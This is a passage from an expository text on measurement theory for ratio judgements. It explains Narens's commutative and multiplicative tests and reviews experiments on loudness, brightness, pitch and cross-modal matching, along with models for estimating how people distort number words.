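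If W(p) = p^k, choosing c = 1/k makes the new distortion function p. For the person in the second row, k is 0.585 and c is about 1.71. Their "twice" stands for a ratio of 1.5 in the original ψ, and 1.5 raised to the power 1.71 is 2, so "twice" is correct on the new scale, as is every other number they give. A researcher is therefore justified in taking numbers at face value when W is a power function, because no judgement of ratios contradicts this scale.

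Bernasconi and colleagues show that even if Stevens's power law fits distance judgments exactly, its exponent may describe how people use numbers rather than how they perceive distance. Suppose people judge the ratio of two distances. They would give the same answers if they perceived a real distance d as d^κ and reported ratios accurately, or if they perceived distance perfectly and W(p) = p^(1/κ).

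The commutative property gives a ratio scale only once the power of ψ is set. If a researcher knows only that each numeral stands for a fixed ratio, both the unit and the power of ψ are free, so ψ is only a log-interval scale. Deciding what one numeral stands for, for instance that "twice" is a ratio of exactly 2, sets the power and leaves only the unit free. Narens's theorem gives a ratio scale in this sense. The choice for "twice" is a convention, but it determines the ratios for "three times" and "six times".

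For the person with the logarithmic W, no convention makes all the numerals right at once. If "twice" is set to 2, then "three times" is 2.58 and "six times" is 3.56. If "six times" is set to 6, then "twice" becomes 2.66. The multiplicative test detects this kind of inconsistency, but it can't detect a distortion that raises all the numerals to the same power.

So a rater who passes both tests may still perceive a ratio of one and a half and call it "twice". This does no harm when a researcher compares ratios, but it distorts differences, as with the rater whose 10, 20 and 40 really stood for 10, 15 and 22.5. An algorithm that learns from differences therefore needs the right power, which can't be worked out from judgements of ratios.

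### Rules for items that people cannot adjust

A listener can adjust a tone until it seems twice as loud, but a rater can't adjust the quality of an essay or chatbot answer in this way, so researchers have to take the items as they are and ask for the ratios. R(y,x) is the ratio a person states when comparing y with x. In the separable representation, ψ(y)/ψ(x) = W(R(y,x)), and each property becomes a rule that stated ratios should satisfy.

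The multiplicative property becomes the triangle rule, which involves three items:

R(b,a) · R(c,b) = R(c,a)

If a rater judges b to be twice as good as a, and c to be three times as good as b, the rater should judge c to be six times as good as a. To derive this rule, let p and q be the first two judged ratios. The true ratio of c to a is the true ratio of b to a multiplied by the true ratio of c to b, which is W(p)W(q). It is also W(R(c,a)), where R(c,a) is the ratio the rater gives when comparing c with a directly. If the multiplicative property holds, W(p)W(q) = W(pq), so W(R(c,a)) = W(pq). Because W is increasing, it never takes the same value twice, so R(c,a) = pq.

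The commutative property becomes the four-item rule:

If R(b,a) = p, R(c,b) = q and R(d,a) = q, then R(c,d) = p.

Suppose again that the person judges b to be twice as good as a, and c three times as good as b. Let d be a fourth item that the person judges to be three times as good as a. The rule predicts that the person will judge c to be twice as good as d. The route from a to c through b is "twice, then three times", and the route through d reverses that order. In symbols, with p = 2 and q = 3, ψ(c) = W(q)W(p)ψ(a) and ψ(d) = W(q)ψ(a). Dividing gives ψ(c)/ψ(d) = W(p), so the person's stated ratio of c to d must be p. This holds for any increasing W, so the rule does not depend on the numbers being accurate.

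The logarithmic rater satisfies the four-item rule but breaks the triangle rule. If answer a has a quality of 10, an answer b that this rater calls twice as good has a quality of 20.4, and an answer c that they call three times as good as b has a quality of 54.0. The fourth answer, which they call three times as good as a, has a quality of 26.5. The ratio of 54.0 to 26.5 is 2.04, which this rater calls "twice", so the four-item rule holds. But the ratio of c to a is 5.40, and the rater will call c nearly nineteen times as good as a, where the triangle rule requires six. The person who adds a fixed 20 units for "three times" breaks the four-item rule. Their items have magnitudes of 10, 20, 40 and 30, and they won't call 40 twice as great as 30 because it is only a third more.

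A researcher can test the triangle rule with any three items. The four-item rule requires an item d whose stated ratio to a equals the stated ratio of c to b, and when the items are fixed, the researcher has to find d instead of having the person produce it. Such matches are common when raters like round numbers, but rounding also makes the comparison less precise. Someone who answers only in whole numbers has to describe a ratio of two and a half as either two or three, so small violations of either rule mean little.

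Ordinary magnitude estimates assign one number to each item, so the ratios between them can't break either rule. If a rater gives three answers 10, 20 and 60, the triangle rule holds automatically, since 20/10 multiplied by 60/20 equals 60/10. Testing the rules requires the rater to compare the items in separate pairs, ideally without being able to look up or work out their earlier answers.

Using fixed items instead of adjustable tones also changes how much passing a test can prove. If every triple in a set of answers obeys the triangle rule, a researcher can build the scale directly by choosing one answer, a, as the reference and giving every answer x the value R(x,a). The rule then guarantees that the stated ratio of any two answers equals the ratio of their values, without requiring a continuum. The four-item rule does not allow this construction. Narens's proof that the commutative property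 yields a scale relies on a continuum of stimuli, which a few dozen answers do not provide. So even if fixed items obey the four-item rule everywhere, this does not prove that the separable representation holds, though any violation counts against it.

### Reading the results of the two tests

With exact data and the supporting conditions in place, the possible outcomes are as follows.

| Commutative property | Multiplicative property | What one may say about the person's numbers |
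|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | A ratio scale exists on which "six times" is a ratio of six |
| Holds | Fails | Each numeral stands for a constant ratio, but not in general the ratio it names |
| Fails | Fails | No scale gives each numeral a constant ratio |
| Fails | Holds | Impossible, since the multiplicative property implies the commutative one |

Because real judgements vary from one trial to the next, a researcher may seem to find the impossible combination, in which the multiplicative property holds but the commutative property fails. The likely explanation is that the multiplicative test had too few trials to detect a failure, or that the commutative violation was due to chance. Any pass calls for the same caution, because two sets of noisy adjustments can look alike when there are too few of them to tell apart. A pass with "twice" and "three times" also doesn't guarantee one with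 "five times" and "seven times". Researchers have to test each person separately, because averaging can hide individual failures, as it can with the power law.

When only the commutative property holds, the numbers still give more information than a ranking. Two pairs with the same stated ratio have the same true ratio, and a pair that the person calls "three times" has a larger ratio than a pair they call "twice". A researcher can also avoid the distortion by using a single numeral. If a person doubles a tone, doubles the result and doubles it again, every step has the same ratio, which the researcher may set to 2. The four tones then have magnitudes of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the researcher can use them to calibrate the other numerals. For the logarithmic rater, "six times" equals 1.83 doublings, whereas a true factor of six equals 2.58. Without such a calibration, the researcher cannot assume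 that "six times" means a factor of 6.

If the multiplicative property fails, Narens writes, methods that assign a stimulus the number named in the instruction "should be looked upon with incredulity". He thinks that matching number words to the ratios they name is then probably of little value for basic research on the senses, though it may still be useful in applied work where people need to communicate how intense something is. He does not recommend abandoning the judgements themselves. As long as the commutative property holds, researchers can still obtain a ratio scale by deriving it from people's responses to number words instead of copying it from the instructions. However, the commutative property alone can't show that people perceive ratios, because people who took each numeral as a fixed step in sensation would also satisfy it.

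Calibration can't help when the commutative property fails. W assigns one ratio to each numeral, but for the person who adds 20 units for "three times", the ratio varies with the starting amount. Their statements may still put items in the right order, so a researcher could keep the order and discard the numbers.

Passing the test for one kind of judgement also doesn't show that another kind uses the same scale. Narens gives the example of loudness in one ear or in both. A person might obey the commutative property with sounds in the left ear and with sounds in the right, but use a different scale for each. If there is one scale, "twice" in the left ear and "three times" in the right should also give the same result in either order. In 2006 Narens knew of no experiment that had tested this, and he believed that a failure would cast serious doubt on the idea of a single loudness scale.

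## What experiments on loudness, pitch and brightness found

Narens suspected in 1996 that the multiplicative property would fail in most experiments. Two psychologists at the University of Regensburg, whom he advised on the design, tested this with loudness and published their results in 2000. Other researchers have since run similar tests on brightness, area, duration and pitch. The commutative property usually held for most people, while the multiplicative property often failed, with pitch as a partial exception. A property counted as holding if nobody found a clear violation, but some of the experiments could have missed a sizeable one.

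### Doubling and tripling a tone

Ten listeners, including the two experimenters, took part in the Regensburg experiment. On each trial a listener heard a half-second tone over headphones, followed by a second tone, and pressed plus and minus buttons until the second seemed, for example, five times as loud as the first. The two tones repeated until the listener was satisfied, which took 37 seconds on average.

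The first tone was at 40 or 55 decibels, and from each level listeners produced tones two, three, five, six and seven times as loud. On other trials they started from a tone they had produced earlier, and either tripled the loudness of a doubled tone or doubled the loudness of a tripled one. The 14 types of trial came in random order, and each listener completed every type 15 times.

The results for a listener known as E.M. were typical. Starting from 40 decibels, E.M. reached 86.5 decibels on average by doubling the loudness and then tripling it, and 86.9 by tripling and then doubling. When asked for a sound "six times as loud", E.M. reached only 81.9.

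The experimenters tested each listener separately at each starting level. They counted a difference as a violation if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. One listener kept hitting the volume limit when starting from the higher level, which left 19 usable tests. The commutative property held in 17 tests, and the multiplicative property failed in 16 of those. Chance would produce about one false alarm in 19 tests, so the two commutative violations could easily be chance, but 16 multiplicative violations are far too many.

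Averaged over seven listeners, the two-step route ended about 5 decibels above "six times". By the engineering rule that loudness doubles with every 10 decibels, that is a factor of about 1.4 in loudness. The two-step route also ended 3.5 to 4 decibels above "seven times", and this reversal was statistically significant in 13 of the 17 tests. The imaginary rater with a logarithmic W would show the same reversal, reaching a ratio of 5.40 in two steps but only 3.92 for "seven times".

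### Could the procedure explain the overshoot?

Listeners adjust the tone twice in the two-step route but only once for "six times". If they turn it up slightly too far every time, like the imaginary person who always overshoots by 20%, that alone would break the multiplicative property.

To check, the experimenters brought back E.M. and another listener, M.B. They asked both to first match the standard (make the tone "one times" as loud) and later make the result six times as loud. Both routes now had two adjustments, so they should end at the same level if a constant overshoot were the whole explanation. The experimenters also varied the adjustable tone's starting level, in case a loud start was raising the answers. The table gives the average final levels in decibels.

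| Listener | Adjustable tone began | "Twice", then "three times" | "Six times" | Match, then "six times" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E.M. | above the standard | 87.2 | 84.4 | 84.7 |
| M.B. | above the standard | 88.8 | 83.6 | 85.0 |
| E.M. | near the standard | 86.4 | 83.0 | 83.6 |
| M.B. | near the standard | 90.3 | 86.1 | 87.7 |

Adding a match raised the result slightly in every row, but never significantly, and "twice, then three times" remained significantly higher. The extra adjustment accounts for less than a fifth of the gap for E.M. and could account for between a quarter and two-fifths for M.B. Both listeners set their matches 2 to 3 decibels too high, which the experimenters attributed to a habit of turning the tone up on the other trials. Two listeners are a small sample, but the multiplicative property failed for both by more than a constant overshoot can explain.

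The volume limit of 95 decibels may also have caused errors. It could stop both orders at the same level and so make the commutative property seem to hold better than it does. But only 22 of 1,995 adjustments came close enough to the limit to cause concern. The limit can't explain why the two-step route ended too high, because it pulls the highest settings down. The experimenters also dropped three recruits after practice because they kept exceeding the limit, so the results leave out the people who turn tones up furthest.

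The experimenters applied the same kind of test to both properties, and only one failed. This was their reply to the objection, sometimes raised against such tests, that precise measurements expose lapses too small to matter in practice. The failure was also large, roughly five times the smallest difference a listener can notice.

### Fractions, brightness, area and duration

Zimmer (2005), in *Examining the validity of numerical ratios in loudness fractionation*, had listeners produce fractions of a loudness and found much the same results as with multiples. The commutative property mostly held, and the multiplicative property mostly failed, even though people might handle "half as loud" better than "twice as loud" because turning a sound down never risks discomfort.

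The pattern also appears in vision. In a 1999 master's thesis at Regensburg, Peißner had people adjust the brightness of circles on a screen. The commutative property held for 8 of 11 people, and the multiplicative property failed for 9 of the 10 he tested for it. Augustin and Maier reported in 2008 that people adjusting the area of circles satisfied the commutative property, but most of their adjustments violated the multiplicative one. Ellermeier and Kattner (2026), in *Cross-modal and intra-modal commutativity of magnitude productions*, describe the same outcome in two studies of how long tones seem to last. The failure of the multiplicative property is therefore not limited to hearing or to very loud sounds.

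### Pitch intervals

Musicians measure the distance between two notes in semitones, so their numbers for pitch might well be veridical. Kattner and Ellermeier (2014), in *Fractionation of pitch intervals*, tested 10 musicians and 11 people without musical training. Participants heard two tones, the second higher than the first, and then another pair starting from the same lower tone. They adjusted the last tone until the second interval seemed a third, a half or two-thirds as large as the first. The first interval was either 12 semitones (an octave) or 17.

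The commutative property requires half of two-thirds of a pitch interval to equal two-thirds of half of it. The multiplicative property requires both to equal a third of the interval. The commutative property failed in 8 of 42 tests and the multiplicative property in 12 of 42, a much lower rate than for loudness. Kattner and Ellermeier conclude that people's numbers for pitch intervals can, in most cases, be taken at face value.

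There are reasons to doubt this. One musician, MH, set a third, a half and two-thirds of the octave at 441, 496 and 554 hertz on average, close to the notes 4, 6 and 8 semitones above the lower tone (440, 494 and 554 hertz). MH could have divided 12 semitones and recalled how those notes sound. Anyone who calculates the answers this way will satisfy the multiplicative property, whatever they perceive. Kattner and Ellermeier themselves suggest that musicians may have relied on the names of intervals.

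The untrained participants probably did not do this, but most of them overlooked part of the task. The octave and the 17-semitone interval ended on the same upper tone, but the 17-semitone interval started lower, so a given fraction of it should end on a lower note. Only 2 of the 11 untrained participants set significantly different notes for the two intervals, compared with 8 of the 10 musicians. The other untrained participants seem to have attended only to the upper tone. This conflicts with one of Narens's supporting conditions, that a larger starting magnitude should lead to a larger result. Many of them still passed both tests.

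Musicians produced six of the eight violations of commutativity, which may only reflect how precise their settings were. AR, a musician, ended at 444 hertz in one order and 448 in the other. The difference was only about a sixth of a semitone, but it counted as a violation because AR's settings varied so little from trial to trial. MD, who had no training, ended at 435 hertz in one order and 472 in the other, a difference of nearly one and a half semitones. This did not count as a violation because MD's settings were so scattered that the difference was not significant.

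### From light to sound and back

Narens had wondered whether sounds in the left and right ears share one loudness scale. In 2010 he, Luce and Steingrimsson studied a similar question with tones of different frequencies. Listeners made a high tone twice as loud as a low one, for example, and then made the low tone three times as loud as the high one they had just set. All four people tested for the commutative property satisfied it, as did four people in a later experiment with squares of different colours. If tones of different frequencies, or lights of different colours, lie on one scale, it is more reasonable to hope that a rater can put a medical correction and a stylistic touch-up on one scale too.

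In 2021 Ellermeier, Kattner and a colleague extended the test to two senses. Twenty people followed instructions such as "make the sound twice as loud as the light is bright", where the light was a grey square on a screen. They followed the instructions in pairs, going from sound to light and back to sound, or from light to sound and back to light, so that the final settings for the two orders were comparable. The commutative property failed in 7 of 40 tests and the multiplicative property in 17 of 40.

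For about three-quarters of the participants, "six times" ended higher than the two-step route, the reverse of what happened with loudness alone. The researchers considered whether people who expect something very loud or bright become less sensitive and then need a stronger stimulus to reach "six times". That should have affected sound more than light, because a computer screen can never get uncomfortably bright, but the results were similar for both. The reversal suggests that W depends on the task as well as the person. If so, a researcher can't measure how someone distorts number words in one task and use that to correct their numbers in another. The evidence is indirect, because different people took part in the two experiments.

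The 2021 experiment did not compare doubling and tripling a sound directly with doing so by way of a light. Both should lead to the same sound level if people use one scale for both senses and judge everything from the same baseline. In their 2026 experiment, Ellermeier and Kattner had 13 people do both. Every sequence began with a 40-decibel sound or a fixed dim light, and each person completed every sequence 15 times.

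The two routes usually gave different results. When the last adjustment was to a sound, the direct route ended higher than the route through the light, by an average of 3.6 decibels for doubling and then tripling and 5.7 decibels for tripling and then doubling. The differences were significant in 18 of 26 individual tests for sound and 10 of 26 for light. The 2010 experiment with high and low tones had shown the same kind of mismatch. But in an unpublished experiment at Darmstadt on the duration of tones of different frequencies, the two routes agreed for six of nine people.

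### What "no violation found" can establish

The next table shows the number of violations of the commutative property in the experiments with full counts, and the number expected by chance if the property held perfectly.

| Judgements | Commutative violations | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Loudness (2000) | 2 of 19 | about 1 |
| Pitch intervals (2014) | 8 of 42 | about 2 |
| Between sound and light (2021) | 7 of 40 | 4 |
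| Between sound and light (2026) | 9 of 26 | 2 or 3 |
| Within sound or within light (2026) | 2 of 26 | 2 or 3 |

Chance produces proportionally more violations in the last three rows because Ellermeier and Kattner used a 10% threshold there instead of 5%. Researchers normally lower the threshold to avoid claiming a difference that doesn't exist. Ellermeier and Kattner hoped to find no difference, and a lower threshold would have made that result easier to get.

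Judgements within loudness and within brightness violated the property no more often than expected by chance. Pitch judgements and the 2026 judgements between senses violated it three or four times as often as expected by chance, so the property evidently fails for some people.

Whether an experiment finds violations also depends on how small a violation it can detect. In the Regensburg experiment, the average of 15 adjustments had a typical standard error of 0.88 decibels, so a listener's two averages had to differ by about 2.4 decibels to count as a violation. The experiment would have missed a true difference of that size about half the time. By the engineering rule, 2.4 decibels is a ratio of about 1.18. The experiment can't rule out violations of commutativity of this size, but they would be only half as large as the multiplicative violation it found.

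Across the 19 tests, doubling first gave the higher result about as often as tripling first, so there is no sign of a small violation that all the listeners shared.

Two adjustments in a row make violations harder to detect, because the second starts from wherever the first ended, including any error. If each adjustment varies by about 3 decibels from trial to trial, and errors in the first carry over fully into the second, the final level varies by about 4.2 decibels. The extra variation affects both orders equally, so it won't create a violation of the commutative property, but it can hide one.

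Ellermeier and Kattner also calculated Bayes factors, because an ordinary significance test can't show that two things are equal. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, here that the commutative property holds and that it fails. For judgements between the senses, 6 of 26 tests favoured the property by more than about three to one, 3 favoured a violation just as strongly, and 17 were undecided. Within a single sense, 10 favoured the property, 2 favoured a violation and 14 were undecided.

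These results are undecided more because of the number of trials than because of the participants. The highest Bayes factor in favour of the property was only 3.8, for someone whose two averages on the brightness measure were almost identical (35.54 and 35.48). With 15 pairs of adjustments, even a person who satisfies the property perfectly can barely exceed the threshold of three to one.

Bayes factors also depend on how large a violation the researcher expects if the property fails. If the researcher expects huge violations, a small difference counts as evidence that the property holds. Ellermeier and Kattner assumed smaller violations in 2026 than in 2021, which made the test less favourable to the commutative property.

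At the University of Tübingen, Kohler and Heller partly repeated the 2021 experiment. Their paper, *About cross-modal commutativity in magnitude production*, found the Bayesian evidence inconclusive. According to Ellermeier and Kattner, 31% of the tests in Kohler's replication showed violations, close to the 35% in their own 2026 experiment, although the replication had more observations than the original. They cite the 31% figure in reply to the objection that their experiments lacked statistical power. But the 2021 experiment had found violations in only 17.5% of tests, and one would expect the rate to rise with more observations if that experiment had missed some real violations.

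*On cross-modal commutativity in magnitude production for loudness and brightness*, which appears to be the full account of the Tübingen work, reports stronger evidence than before for the property in some participants and against it in others. The results for the whole group remained inconclusive. If everyone obeyed the property, extra data should have strengthened the evidence for it in nearly everyone. The mixed result makes it more likely that people really differ, or that many of them violate the property slightly.

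Ellermeier and Kattner's 2026 averages for each participant suggest a small violation that many people share. When participants went from sound to light and back to sound, doubling first gave a louder result than tripling first for all 13 of them. If the order made no difference, the chance of all 13 leaning the same way would be about 1 in 4,000. The average difference was 2.6 decibels, and only six of the 13 individual tests reached significance at the 10% level. Counting individual passes and failures would therefore suggest that the property holds for about half the group, even though all 13 leaned the same way. The effect was much weaker when people adjusted sounds directly, averaging about half a decibel. It was absent when they went from light to sound and back to light, where seven leaned one way and six the other.

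### Internal reference points

Heller (2023), in *A common representation of perceived intensity and the near-miss to cross-modal commutativity*, offers an explanation for small, systematic violations of this kind. His theory builds on Luce's and keeps the idea that people use one scale of intensity for both senses. It adds that people judge each stimulus against an internal reference, roughly the level from which they start counting. The instruction "make the sound three times as loud as the light is bright" involves two references, one for the light and one for the sound. The reverse instruction involves two more. The reference for light might depend on whether the light is the standard or the stimulus that the person adjusts.

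In symbols, if a person adjusts stimulus y to be p times as intense as standard x, then

ψ(y) − r_y = W(p) · (ψ(x) − r_x)

where r_x and r_y are the references, expressed on the same scale as ψ. If both are zero, this is the separable representation.

Suppose someone takes numbers at face value and starts from a sound with a magnitude of 10. Their reference is always zero, except that they count brightness from 2 when adjusting the light. They are asked to make the light twice as intense as the sound, so they set it to 2 × 10 + 2 = 22. They are then asked to make the sound three times as intense as that light, so they set it to 66. If they triple first and then double, the light goes to 32 and the sound to 64. The commutative property fails by about 3%, although the person has a single scale and treats every number correctly. If they had also counted brightness from 2 when adjusting the sound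 to match the light, both orders would have ended at 60.

Kohler and Heller state that the commutative property holds between senses if and only if each reference stays the same whether its stimulus is the standard or the one being adjusted. Heller analysed the 2021 data and found large, systematic differences between the references in the two roles. According to Ellermeier and Kattner, the reference was higher for the adjusted stimulus in all but one participant. The theory then predicts that doubling first ends slightly higher than tripling first, as in the example. Heller calls this a "near-miss" to the commutative property.

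References can also explain why direct and cross-sense routes end in different places. Suppose the same person counts loudness from 0 when comparing two sounds, but from 1 when comparing a sound with a light, whichever one they are adjusting. If their reference for brightness also stays the same whether they are adjusting the light or the sound, doubling and tripling through the light takes the sound from 10 to 55 in either order. Doubling and tripling it directly takes it to 60, also in either order, so both routes satisfy the commutative property.

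Heller estimated the references from the same data that he wanted to explain, so new data provide a fairer test. The 2026 results partly support his explanation. All 13 participants leaned in the predicted direction when they finished on a sound, but they showed no such lean when they finished on a light, although higher references for adjusted sounds should have produced one in both cases.

The theory also changes what the commutative test can show when people compare different senses. In Luce's version, a failure was evidence against a common scale, but in Heller's, people can use one scale across senses and still fail because their references shift. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the result whether the senses share a scale unless they can measure or control the references separately.

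Ellermeier and Kattner acknowledge that the explanation came after the results, and that context effects could also account for them. One candidate is the regression effect, in which people avoid extreme settings of whatever they adjust. It would lead them to set a doubled light a little too bright and a tripled light a little too dim. The final sound would then be louder when they triple first and double second than when they do the reverse, as Heller's theory also predicts.

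Ellermeier and Kattner suggest separating these explanations by giving people an explicit reference, such as by changing the background light or noise, and checking whether their settings shift as predicted. *Cross-modal matching and internal references* describes a repeat of a 1965 experiment by Stevens and Marks, in which people match the brightness of a light to the loudness of a noise and vice versa, to see whether the references depend on the role. Naumann and Oelert, in *Beyond the Regression Effect*, tried to remove the roles by having people choose the more intense of two stimuli instead of adjusting one.

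## Estimating how people distort numbers

If a person's judgements satisfy the commutative property but not the multiplicative one, a researcher can try to estimate from them the ratio W(p) that the person means by each number p, and then replace p with W(p). For example, if someone's "six times" turns out to mean a ratio of eight, the researcher replaces that person's 6 with 8.

### Working out W from one person's answers

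In the separable representation, W turns the stated ratio R(y,x) into the ratio of the two magnitudes, ψ(y)/ψ(x). Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

ln W(R(y,x)) = ln ψ(y) − ln ψ(x)

Every judgement gives one equation of this kind. The unknowns are the magnitude of each item and the shape of W. The equations don't determine the unit or the power of ψ, so the researcher must first fix them, for example by giving one item the value 1 and deciding that "twice" means 2. The researcher then finds the magnitudes and the increasing curve W that bring the two sides of all the equations as close together as possible.

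The remaining differences, called residuals, show whether the model fits the person's answers. If someone says "three times" for two pairs, but the rest of their answers imply that one pair is much further apart than the other, no W can fit all their answers and the residuals will be large.

Bernasconi, Choirat and Seri, in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process and the Theory of Measurement*, fitted W separately for each of 69 students who had compared the distances of Italian cities from Milan. Student 23 is a good example because the answers can be recovered from the published estimates. From nearest to farthest, the cities are Turin, Venice, Rome, Naples and Palermo. The student called each city twice as far as the one before it, four times as far as the one two places before, six times as far as the one three places before, and Palermo eight times as far as Turin.

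These answers break the triangle rule, since four doublings make 16, not 8. But a single W fits them exactly. If each step down the list is a ratio of r, then "twice" means r, "four times" means r², "six times" means r³ and "eight times" means r⁴. The residuals are zero for any r. The table shows the corrected distances for two choices of r.

| City | Distance from Milan in km | Actual ratio to Turin | Corrected, if "twice" means 2 | Corrected, if "twice" means 1.63 |
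|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turin | 124 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Venice | 247 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Rome | 491 | 4.0 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Naples | 658 | 5.3 | 8 | 4.4 |
| Palermo | 885 | 7.1 | 16 | 7.1 |

The student's uncorrected "eight times" for Palermo was nearly right, but the first correction changes it to 16. The second gets Palermo right but puts Venice and Rome too close. No value of r gives the real map. The student may have had a mistaken idea of where the cities are, in which case the corrected scale may describe that idea accurately. Or the student may never have thought in ratios, and just added two for each place down the list. The fit is perfect either way, so a good fit shows only that a person's answers are consistent with some W.

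### The experiment with 69 students

The students were studying economics in Italy. For each of the ten possible pairs of cities, they said which was farther from Milan and how many times as far, using a whole number from 1 to 9. They could use calculators and paper, and more accurate answers earned them more money.

In their first analysis, Bernasconi and colleagues fitted one ψ and one W to the whole group. They approximated both curves with polynomials in the logarithms, rather than assuming a particular formula for either. They then compared three models. In the most permissive, the stated ratio could depend on the two distances in any smooth way. The second was the separable representation, and the third was Stevens's model, in which both ψ and W are power functions.

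The score used to choose between the models rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The separable representation, with four parameters for its curves, scored slightly better than the permissive model, with six. Stevens's model, with one, scored far worse. The test statistic against it was 207, and anything above about 8 would have been significant at the 5% level. This is overwhelming evidence against Stevens's model. The separable representation has weaker support, because the only evidence for it is that the permissive model did no better on ten pairs of cities.

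The individual analysis used a simpler curve. If z is the difference between the logarithms of two magnitudes, then

ln R = z + βz³

When β is zero, the person's numbers need no correction. When β is negative, the person understates ratios, and understates larger ratios more. Bernasconi and colleagues rejected a β of zero for 47 of the 69 students. Most students understated large ratios, and only four tended to overstate them. The distortion in W accounted for more of the inconsistency in the answers than random error did.

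The other 22 students were not all good judges of ratios. The estimated weights for one of them, student 14, put Rome closer to Milan than Turin is. With only ten answers from each person, the test can easily miss a distortion when the answers are erratic.

Requiring whole-number answers may also have created some of the distortion. Naples is 1.34 times as far from Milan as Rome is, but a student who wanted to say it was farther had to answer at least two. Rounding up like this makes the product of several small ratios too large, and the fit then attributes the discrepancy to W instead of to rounding. Bernasconi and colleagues reply that they got similar results in another experiment, in which people could answer with any number.

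For most of the students, the correction moved the ratio between the farthest and nearest cities further from its true value of 7.1. For student 3, it made Palermo 180 times as far as Turin. The cubic curve is part of the reason. With this student's β, it rises until the true ratio reaches about 44 and then falls, so beyond that point a larger ratio would get a smaller number. Requiring W to increase everywhere would rule this out. Some of the other errors may come from the choice of power, which the formula sets by assuming that the numbers given for very small ratios are accurate.

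The Analytic Hierarchy Process, which gives the paper its title, is a method for making decisions. People say how many times as important or as good one option is as another, and the method converts their answers into priorities. Its users have long attributed inconsistent answers to random error. Bernasconi and colleagues suggest either correcting the answers with the estimated W or telling people how they tend to distort ratios, so that they can adjust. The city experiment is stronger evidence that people distort ratios systematically than that correcting their answers with W works.

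### What a fitted exponent measures

Many researchers still fit Stevens's power law without estimating W. Bernasconi and Seri worked out what their exponents mean if the separable representation is true. Suppose that people compare stimuli of different intensities with a fixed standard. Plotted on logarithmic axes, their answers follow a curve that depends on both ψ and W, and the fitted exponent is roughly the slope of that curve near the middle of the stimuli. At any point, the slope is

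(slope of ln ψ against ln I) / (slope of ln W against ln p)

where I is the stimulus intensity and p is the stated ratio. The exponent therefore mixes how people perceive the stimulus with how they use numbers.

If the imaginary person with the logarithmic W from earlier perceived magnitude in exact proportion to intensity, ψ would have an exponent of 1. But the fitted exponent would be about 0.67 for stimuli just above the standard and about 2 for stimuli around three times as intense as the standard. A researcher might conclude that the person's senses work differently at the two levels, when the difference comes only from how the person interprets numbers.

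Bernasconi and Seri checked their formula on a loudness experiment, published by Green and Luce in 1974, in which six listeners judged 20 tones. The exponent, when fitted to six neighbouring tones at a time, changed along the range and closely followed the local slope of the curve. Yet the logarithms of each listener's judgments had a correlation of between 0.98 and 1.00 with a straight line, and the group average had one of 0.998. A correlation of 0.99 is therefore poor evidence that someone's numbers follow a power law.

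### Fagot's tests of stated ratios

Most tests of the commutative and multiplicative properties have used productions. Fagot (1978), in *A theory of relative judgment*, instead tested rules for the ratios people state, using nine published data sets on attributes such as heaviness, brightness, area and the strength of a smell. He also tested the rules separately on the data of each of 15 people from the brightness experiment.

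Fagot compared three models. In the classical model, people report the ratio of two magnitudes correctly. In the constant-bias model, they multiply every ratio by the same factor β. In the relative-bias model, the factor depends on the larger item of the pair. Each model implies rules that stated ratios should follow, and we can check these rules without first building a scale. In the table, a, b, c and d run from the smallest item to the largest, so every stated ratio is a fraction.

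| Model | R(a,b) equals | Rule that the model adds | Data sets that broke the rule | Individuals who broke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | ψ(a)/ψ(b) | R(a,b) · R(b,c) = R(a,c) | 7 of 9 | 9 of 15 |
| Constant bias | β · ψ(a)/ψ(b) | R(a,b) · R(b,d) = R(a,c) · R(c,d) | 4 of 9 | 5 of 15 |
| Relative bias | β_b · ψ(a)/ψ(b) | R(a,d) · R(b,c) = R(a,c) · R(b,d) | 2 of 9 | 3 of 15 |

The classical model's rule is the triangle rule, and the constant-bias model must also satisfy the last rule in the table. Whenever the triangle rule failed, the direct judgement was more extreme than the two-step product. The median β in the data sets that violated the triangle rule was about 1.34. With that bias, someone who judges a to be half of b, and b to be half of c, will judge a to be less than a fifth of c, whereas the triangle rule requires a quarter.

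A researcher can easily undo a constant bias by dividing every stated ratio by β, which is W(p) = p/β in the notation of the separable representation. A relative bias is harder to undo, because the ratio that "half" stands for then changes with the larger item, so no single W exists. Among the seven data sets and nine individuals that broke the triangle rule, the constant-bias model was adequate in only five cases. Allowing a separate bias for each larger item raised this to 11. Fagot's result that the loosest model generally passed therefore doesn't show that one curve can correct a rater's numbers.

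Most of the data were averages, which can hide what individuals do. The smell data showed no systematic errors, but they were so scattered that the two sides of the rules agreed poorly. Fagot did not try a curved W, which would break the second and third rules as well as the first.

The models make different predictions about what happens when people judge a pair in both orders. If a is half of b, then b should be twice a, and the two stated ratios should multiply to 1. The constant-bias model predicts that they multiply to β². With a β of 1.34, that is about 1.8, so a person who judges a to be half of b would judge b to be about 3.6 times a. Fagot derived this prediction but did not test it.

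There is some evidence that people treat fractions and multiples differently. In *Global Psychophysical Judgments of Intensity*, Luce and Steingrimsson (2005) replotted data from a 1961 experiment in which nine listeners judged tones against five standards, each called 10. The five sets of answers lay on one curve for tones louder than the standard, but not for softer tones. Luce and Steingrimsson suggest that people feel crowded at the low end of the number scale, especially below 1. Raters would avoid fractions if they were asked only how many times better the better answer is, but this would also hide any failure of the reverse judgement.

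### Luce's theory and the free power

Ratio judgements alone cannot fix the power of ψ. Luce's theory of global psychophysics gets further by adding a second kind of judgement. Listeners hear one tone in the left ear and another in the right, and adjust a further tone until it sounds as loud as the pair. In the simplest version of the theory, loudness adds across the ears:

ψ(both ears) = ψ(left alone) + ψ(right alone)

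If the left tone alone has a loudness of 4 and the right tone alone a loudness of 5, the pair has a loudness of 9. Squaring these values would fit ratio judgements equally well, but 16 and 25 do not add up to 81. Requiring loudness to add therefore leaves only one possible power.

The theory also extends ratio production to intervals. A listener hears a soft tone y and a louder tone x, and adjusts a third tone z until the step from y to z seems p times the step from y to x. In symbols,

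W(p) = (ψ(z) − ψ(y)) / (ψ(x) − ψ(y))

When y is silent, this is the separable representation.

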